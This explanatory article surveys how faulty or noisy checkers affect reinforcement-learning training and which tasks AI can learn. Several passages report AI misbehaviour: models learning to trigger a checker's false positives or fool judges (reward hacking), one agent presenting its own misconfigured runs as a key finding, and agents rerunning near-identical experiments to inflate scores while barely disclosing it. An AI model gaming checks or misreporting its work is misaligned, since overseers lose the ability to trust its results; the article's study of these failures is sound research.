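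The 92% can mislead, because in the example GRPO reinforces only the two attempts that share a wrong answer. The method can still work on small sets. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 12.9% to 40.2%, although the model may have seen those problems before.

Longer training on rewards based only on the model's own outputs usually fails. In a study by Bingxiang He and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, every such reward eventually led to collapse, by about step 1,000 even in the most stable settings. In one run with majority votes, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. When a wrong answer becomes more common, it gets more votes, and training then makes it even more common.

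The damage can start before average accuracy falls. In another study, three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, even though their accuracy on a single try stayed level or rose.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) is a counterexample. Its method directs learning towards the reasoning and away from the words of the final answer. The paper reports stable training and results comparable to those from real answer keys, in models with at most 7 billion parameters. Because the method has no outside check, it cannot correct an answer that the model consistently gets wrong.

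### Asking for a proof

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds an outside check to a vote among the model's answers. The model attempts each problem eight times, and a separate system translates the problem and the most common answer into Lean and looks for a proof. If the system finds a proof, the attempts with that answer earn the reward. Each problem needs one check instead of one for every different answer.

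If the system fails to prove the majority answer, the method sets that answer aside and favours the most common of the other answers, even though a failed search doesn't show that the majority answer is wrong. Suppose four attempts answer 7, three answer 12 and one answers 15, and the system can't prove 7. The advantages are then about −0.02 for 7, +0.84 for 12 and −2.42 for 15, so the model moves towards 12 without any evidence that 12 is right.

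Chen and colleagues trained three models on mathematics and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks:

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Proof, otherwise the runner-up | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Proof, otherwise nothing | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, otherwise the majority vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

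The proof check roughly matched a full answer key, although it rejected 12% of right answers and about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong.

Chen and colleagues take the bottom row as evidence that rewarding an unproved majority answer speeds up collapse. But as they describe it, that scheme rewards the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds, which makes it equivalent to a plain vote. The two schemes still gave results 4.4 and 7.3 points apart on the Qwen models, so chance or some other difference between runs could also explain why the proof check beat voting by 2.8 and 2.5 points on those models.

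### Buying the most useful labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that wrong majority answers cause the collapse. Training stayed stable when they removed those answers. They then tested whether correct answers to 20% of the problems would be enough.

A label is most useful where it changes the training signal most. Wang and colleagues calculate the advantages of all attempts at a problem twice, once with the right answer as the key and once with the majority answer, and measure the distance between the two lists:

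gap = √(sum of (true advantage − majority advantage)²)

For eight attempts, this gives:

| Answers | Gap |
|---|---|
| The majority is right | 0 |
| The answers vary and none is right | 2.83 |
| Four share a wrong answer and two are right | 5.02 |
| Five share a wrong answer and three are right | 5.66 |

In the last row, the two signals are exact opposites, so the best labels to buy are those for problems the model can solve but usually gets wrong.

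A developer can't calculate the gap before buying the label, so the team's method, CARE, estimates it. Two small classifiers use the spread of answers, the length of the attempts and the model's internal activations. CARE buys labels for the problems with the largest expected gaps, keeps majority answers that look reliable at a reduced weight, and drops the remaining problems. These are average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

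| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% bought at random, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% bought with CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Correct answers to all problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labeling randomly chosen problems didn't prevent collapse. Training on those labels alone worked better than adding majority votes for the other 80% of problems, because the wrong votes did more harm than the right ones did good. Dropping doubtful problems also matters. When Wang and colleagues used the true gap to choose which problems to label but kept the majority votes for all the others, the 4-billion-parameter model scored only 35.0.

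Even an inaccurate outside check can help if it is used only to weight the votes. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker whose acceptances were right only 25 to 39% of the time. Weighting the votes with it beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using it as a strict filter made results worse.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a checker's error rates can adjust the reward instead of buying more verdicts. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two methods. The "backward" correction removes the average effect of the errors. For a verdict r of 1 or 0, this means

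corrected reward = (r − false positive rate) / J

If a checker accepts 20% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of right ones, J (one minus the sum of the two error rates) is 0.7, so an acceptance gets a reward of +1.14 and a rejection gets −0.29. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 for a right attempt and 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0 for a wrong one, as with a perfect checker. But if the rates are 50% and 40%, J is 0.1 and the rewards become +5 and −5, so a few mistaken verdicts can dominate an update.

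GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel this correction, so developers have to apply it afterward. Egashira and colleagues say that Cai and colleagues' correction effectively changes the learning rate.

The "forward" correction needs only the false negative rate. A developer can estimate that rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers had added errors that depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, the corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also estimates the error rates first, and Gupta and Joshi report that it gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics with real reward models.

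These corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every problem. Wrong answer keys break that assumption, and the forward correction failed on wrong keys that Zhu and Kang created from a model's own mistakes. Nobody has tested either method against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

Error rates can also change during training, because a model that learns to pass incomplete tests raises the false positive rate. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents NOPO, which avoids estimating these rates by making rejected attempts less likely and never directly reinforcing accepted ones. On programming problems with public tests, every rejected program was wrong, but so were 20 to 67% of the accepted ones. NOPO has more effect on problems where more attempts pass, and no effect when all attempts fail.

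On one set of programming problems, a model trained with NOPO solved 67.0% within 512 attempts, compared with 48.5% after GRPO and 51.1% before training. With a single attempt, GRPO was better, solving 37.2% compared with 26.9% for NOPO. NOPO is therefore more useful for a search with a reliable final check than for a user who wants one answer.

### How often does training need a trusted check?

In the earlier arithmetic experiments, some faults in the checker stalled training and others made accuracy collapse. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using it on every tenth step mostly fixed the stalls but only slowed the collapse. Preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

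The runs had 500 steps with 256 attempts per step, so the two schedules needed 12,800 and 64,000 trusted verdicts. If each verdict took a human reviewer ten minutes at $50 an hour, the schedules would cost about $107,000 and $533,000, respectively.

The model usually kept producing the trigger but combined it with correct working. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so the model learned almost entirely from the trusted steps.

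Checking individual answers may be more efficient. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that you can't tell which accepted answers are wrong from the attempts and the checker's verdicts alone. That record would look the same if all the accepted answers were right, so detecting errors requires outside information about correctness.

In one test of audits, a small Qwen model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were right. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were right. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers and using the results to make the exposed errors less likely gave 95.2% right answers, while auditing every accepted answer gave 97.2%.

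This case is unusually favourable. The wrong answers that passed came from copying the hint, so each audit gave information about the others, whereas faults in real programs have much less in common. The model had also seen examples of right answers before reinforcement learning began.

### How widely researchers have tested these remedies

Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against random errors, systematic errors and exploitable false positives at once. Only seven of the studies they reviewed tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

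| Remedy | Tested in training against | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, then a small model | Right answers that rules reject | Whether models learn to fool the second checker |
| Proof of the majority answer | Wrong votes in mathematics | Larger models and repeated runs |
| Targeted labels | Wrong votes in mathematics and logic | Tasks without short answers |
| Correction for error rates | Errors with stable average rates | Exploitable false positives |
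| Regular trusted checks | Faults added to an arithmetic checker | Real checkers with several faults |
| Audits of accepted answers | One shortcut in a digit task | Varied errors and mistaken audits |

Some defences have been tried only on fixed sets of answers. One team trained a judge to reject incomplete answers, which cut its approval rate for meaningless stock phrases to 0.1%, but the team didn't use the judge to train a model. Methods for combining judges with correlated errors haven't been tested in training either.

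Training a judge to resist known tricks may not protect it from others. In another study, researchers trained judges to reject specific tokens that had fooled them. This prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but a new search found tokens that still fooled the improved judges 9 to 31% of the time.

Repairing a faulty checker can be cheaper than working around it. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that used 16 attempts per task to predict which of MBPP's test suites would reward wrong programs. Fixing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives, where wrong programs were rewarded. In another study, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

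## Which tasks become trainable and deployable

If feedback limits what AI can learn, the quality of a task's checker should help predict when AI will master that task. Jason Wei generalized this idea in July 2025 as the "verifier's law", which predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Even after AI masters a task, people may have to keep checking its results, because a model can be trained on problems with known answers and later used on problems without them.

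### Two versions of the claim

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
- A checker can judge a solution within seconds.
- Checkers can judge many solutions at once.
- The verdict closely follows the quality of the solution.
- The verdict ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

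Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties. He notes that most benchmarks lack the fifth, a graded score, but that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples produces one.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar argument in November 2025. He said an environment should be resettable, so a model can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automated process can score each one. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes his summary that traditional software easily automates what people can specify, while AI easily automates what they can verify.

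Wei's list omits Karpathy's first condition, that the task can be repeated. A task may be easy to check but impossible to repeat. Neither list includes the one-off cost of building the checker.

Karpathy has since put the claim more cautiously. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of a 2026 talk, he thinks that AI will eventually automate everything and that verifiability mainly determines the order. A single success on a hard-to-check task doesn't contradict that version, so testing it requires comparing how fast AI improves at different tasks.

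### Fast progress where checking is easy

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9%, according to the newsletter Latent Space, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November.

Both scores came from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. MindStudio, which sells AI tools, says this setup keeps a model's reasoning from one step to the next, and that the older models in OpenAI's comparison ran under less favourable conditions. On the standard setup, ARC Prize measured 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the adaptation added about 30 points. Going from under 1% to 70% in eight months is still extremely fast. The ARC Prize team considers this a real advance in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

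Progress was similarly quick at *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the lowest difficulty.

Solutions to old ciphers are also easy to check, because only the right key turns a long message into readable text. With a very short message, several keys may produce something readable. In October 2026 the news agency AFP reported that people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of historical ciphers that autumn. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers, said AI had solved most of them since mid-September. These solutions could be checked without an answer key, which in many cases did not exist.

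Agents have also translated very large programs from one programming language to another. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days. Translations are unusually easy to test because a developer can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results. This comparison covers only the inputs somebody tries, and it treats the old program's bugs as correct.

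All these cases fit the law, but they don't isolate its cause, because models also became much better at reasoning in 2026. That would have helped with ciphers and puzzles even if developers had not trained on anything similar.

### Checkable tasks that lagged

Computer use is the best-known exception. In June 2026, Patel blamed its slow progress mainly on the difficulty of repeating tasks. But *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* also mentions that visual input takes up many tokens, about a million for an hour of video. Test results may also understate what models can do. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* points out that an agent capable of doing a task may fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

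The lag in computer use has since shrunk. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. If computer use catches up soon, its slow start will be stronger evidence for Karpathy's emphasis on resetting than against the law. It could equally be evidence for the visual-data explanation, since nobody has varied one factor while holding the other fixed.

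Another omission in the law matters for long tasks: it considers how long a check takes but not how long an attempt takes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) described a run on one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, a coding benchmark, in which the AI worked for 19 days without human help at a cost of $2,600. Even if checks were instant, an agent could complete only 19 such attempts in a year, one after another. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56% of the benchmark.

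Board games should be among the easiest tasks to train for, as AlphaZero showed, because their exact rules let a model practise over millions of games. In July, however, another issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, and reported that they struggled. A developer still has to decide that a particular game is worth the effort of training.

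*Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* gives another example of how much depends on developers' choices. Karpathy attributes GPT-4's jump in chess ability over GPT-3.5 to what OpenAI put into the training data. Chess was equally easy to check for both models, so checkability can't explain the difference.

Mathematics is as checkable for OpenAI as for Anthropic, so differences between the companies provide a further test. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, uses Epoch's scale, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The two companies' priorities or methods probably account for some of this. However, the best overall score on the scale has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the three-point gap in software engineering equals only about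 11 weeks of progress.

Commercial priority is also hard to separate from checkability. Companies invest heavily in coding because customers pay for it and because tests make it easy to train models to code. A fair comparison would need a valuable field whose work is hard to check and that has received similar investment.

### Forecasting, where the answer comes late

Forecasting violates Wei's second condition, because nobody can score a prediction about next June until next June. Yet AI forecasters have nearly caught up with professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares teams of the ten best bots with teams of professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus. A negative score means that the bots did worse:

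| Season | Bots' average score per question against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still have some advantage, since four of the ten beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes similar results on another benchmark, ForecastBench, where AI agents and skilled forecasters were statistically indistinguishable by July. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

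This may be partly because developers can avoid waiting for outcomes. If a model's training text ends in January, developers can ask it in December about events from February to November and score each answer immediately. The model must not be able to look up what happened, and the supply of good questions is limited.

The verdicts are also very noisy. A common score for a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time. A forecaster who always says 70% scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, or 0.21 on average. One who always says 60% averages 0.22. That 0.01 difference is so small compared with the variation between questions that it takes about 340 independent questions before the better forecaster's lead is twice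 its standard error.

It is also unclear how much special training these systems have had. According to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), an AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that guides it through a long research process. If the general model learned to reason and do research by training on other tasks, forecasting needed little feedback of its own. That would count against a strict reading of the law, in which how easily a task can be checked determines progress on it, and would make transfer between tasks much more important.

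### Work that people have to grade

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. People graded the results against the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that every piece of work would have been rejected or needed revision.

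Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style, while a human designer made a simple one.

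In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

This is good evidence that hard-to-check work lags behind. But "none on any task" makes the models look worse than they are, because Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 became able to do it, and a test that drops tasks once models can do them will always show models failing.

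Some of the scores are also hard to reconcile with the law. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's scale of ordinary benchmarks, so something other than ability at checkable tasks must explain the gap. Fable 5.2's average of 82% is also well above October's best. If the two rounds are comparable, models improved considerably within weeks at work that only people can grade.

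Models couldn't have replaced the human graders, because they preferred their own output to better work by people.

Whole freelance projects show a similar lag. HRD America's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that AI is improving more slowly on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how many of these projects it can complete, than on benchmarks of separate skills. Agents could produce polished visual work that impressed people, but they had more trouble with complex projects that had detailed specifications. That difficulty points the other way, because a specification should make work easier to check. Agents probably struggle with these projects because a detailed specification also gives them more ways to fail, while someone judging by general impression may overlook faults.

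Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged a short video that Fable 5.2 made from a single prompt to be at the level of a human expert. This is one person's opinion of one demonstration, but it suggests that models can become good at creative work too. He still finds models uneven, but simple errors are no longer the main reason, so the gaps are harder to describe.

### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

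Patel says AI companies are betting that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach them general problem-solving skills. If this works, the supply of checkers limits which tasks developers can use for training, but not which tasks models can eventually do.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, rather than teaching it new skills. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With enough attempts, the original model solved as many problems as the trained one.

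Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that this measure rewards guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.999^1024) of hitting the right answer within 1,024 attempts.

Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. A model judge checked the reasoning several times, and the researchers inspected some cases by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that another team had trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the trained version now stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on two easier problem sets, because the original model could already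 solve most of them. A trained 7-billion-parameter model also kept its lead on most versions of a programming benchmark, where running the code makes lucky guesses much less likely.

Training on final answers can improve reasoning even though the check looks only at the answer. The formula for noisy checkers helps explain why. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, the answer check is an imperfect checker of reasoning with a Youden's index above zero, so sound reasoning gets a higher average reward.

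But the same trained model showed no gain on Minerva, a set of problems that includes many physics questions and free-form answers. Wen and colleagues think this is probably because all its training problems were mathematical and had whole-number answers. Both the subject and the answer format changed, so the result doesn't show which of them blocked the transfer. The result also comes from only one model with a narrow training set, so it is weak evidence about how well skills transfer when a company trains on thousands of environments.

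Task length may be another barrier. Patel cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model may get worse when contexts are much longer than those it was trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into the remark.

More varied training seems to help skills carry over to other tasks. The automated safety researchers' improvements, for example, carried over only when the agents had optimised several benchmarks at once. AI forecasting is further evidence of this if general models learned it mostly from other tasks. I expect training on checkable work to carry over well to closely related skills and unevenly to work that depends on taste or on long-delayed results.

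### How the claim could turn out to be wrong

The verifier's law can become circular if people decide which tasks were easy to check after seeing the results. Someone could say that forecasting succeeded because past questions have known answers, and that computer use improved slowly because websites are hard to reset. Both explanations are plausible, but people could explain any result this way.

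InnovationEval shows how easily this happens. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes this test, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better training method. The goal had a numerical score, yet the best result was only 15% of the improvement that a recent human method had achieved, after allowing for training time. Each score required a training run and varied by chance, so a defender could argue that the task lacked at least two of Wei's five properties. That argument is stronger than a critic's claim that AI failed a checkable task, but it would be more convincing if somebody had rated the task before the test.

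The word "solvable" also makes the claim hard to disprove. If AI hasn't solved an easy-to-check problem, a defender can say that the problem has no solution or that AI needs more time. Wei's forecast of "the next few years" is more useful because it has a rough deadline.

His main evidence has a selection problem too. He argues that AI has solved most benchmarks so far and that most are easy to check. He acknowledges that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular. This leaves few of them for comparison, so most solved benchmarks would be easy to check even if checkability had no effect on whether AI could solve them.

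*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes one way to fill the gap, in which people assess in detail how AI handles long, messy tasks such as building a C compiler or running a small shop. These tests use small samples and often need human intervention. They also measure progress less precisely because disagreement between graders hides small improvements.

A fair test would first rate many tasks on Wei's and Karpathy's conditions, and on the amount of training data, the money invested and the length of each task. The claim would fail if, several years later, AI had improved no faster on the checkable tasks than on comparable tasks that were hard to check. It would also be weakened if years of serious training failed on a solvable task with all the listed properties. A less expensive experiment would train copies of one model on the same task with better and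 worse checkers. The studies with deliberately wrong verdicts already did this, and better checkers usually led to better models. They support the claim that better checkers help on a single task much more strongly than the claim about which tasks AI will master first.

### A learned task may still need a checker

A task may be easier to check in training than in use, or the other way round:

| Task | Checker in training | Checker in use |
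|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem in Lean | Lean's kernel | Lean's kernel, once somebody has read the statement |
| Solve a new physics problem | Answer keys to old problems | Often none |
| Change a large program | Tests for past changes | The project's tests and a maintainer |
| Design a logo for a new café | Other people's taste | The owner, in seconds |
| Write a biography | Fact-checks of a sample | Sometimes only the person it describes |

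O'Reilly gives an example of the last case. When the programmer Tim Bray read an AI-written biography of himself, he found some big errors and many subtle ones that nobody else would have noticed. Some of the cited sources didn't support the text at all.

Even when a computer has checked a proof in Lean, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI reviewed and affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between particles. OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof.

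Agents may also overstate their results, which gives people a reason to check them. In InnovationEval, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would raise their scores. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention it at all. Owen and Bye report that researchers therefore had to check every result. Where human judgment is unreliable, such errors may go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues cite this danger as one reason for limiting their automated researchers to problems with objective benchmarks.

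Checking every result limits how much time AI can save. In GDPval, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review somebody else's work. Suppose the AI's own time costs nothing, the reviewer notices every fault, and the expert redoes any work that fails. If p is the share of acceptable results, the average time per task is

109 + (1 − p) × 404 minutes

| Acceptable results | Average expert time | Speed compared with doing it alone |
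|---|---|---|
| 25% | 412 minutes | 0.98 times |
| 50% | 311 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 75% | 210 minutes | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 149 minutes | 2.7 times |
| 100% | 109 minutes | 3.7 times |

If the model's success rate is below about 27%, using it takes longer than doing the work alone. If the expert reviews everything, even a model that never makes a mistake makes the expert only 3.7 times as fast. Repairing faulty work is often quicker than starting again, which would improve the results in the middle rows. Subtle errors would make them worse, because a 109-minute review won't catch all of them.

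### The queue behind AI-found flaws

In software security, AI produces findings much faster than people can deal with them. Confirming a flaw is usually quick, but a maintainer then has to understand the cause, write a fix, test that it doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it.

Anthropic publishes a list of flaws that its AI has found. In November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That means about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. This figure doesn't measure how many flaws maintainers will eventually repair, because some of the others may be recent or may have fixes that the list doesn't show yet.

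Working faster also has risks. *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) reports that bank executives and the US National Security Agency told Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had caused recent outages. A fix can close a security hole and still stop a payment system from working, and testing only whether the flaw is gone won't reveal that.

A queue like this grows whenever reports arrive faster than people can handle them. If a project's maintainers can deal with 20 reports a day and agents send 50, the backlog grows by 30 a day. After 30 working days it contains 900 reports, and a new one waits 45 working days. A model that was better at finding flaws would make the wait longer, because it would add more reports.

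Scientific publishing has the same problem, because AI can write a paper in minutes while a reviewer needs hours to read it. The software researcher Martin Monperrus says to "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and wants automated review for automated papers. But automated reviewers aren't reliable enough to work alone. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying on one such system by itself. It found three kinds of failure when reviewers also examined the materials behind AI-written papers.

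Whether to check every result also depends on what a mistake would cost. If a thorough review costs $86, as in GDPval, and 1% of results contain a serious fault, finding each fault costs $8,600 on average. Reviewing everything is worthwhile only if a missed fault would cost more than that. An outage at a bank easily would, but an error in a basic chart usually wouldn't, and it is often obvious at a glance. Epoch AI now partly automates its basic charts, although Fable 5.1 gets them right on the first try only most of the time.
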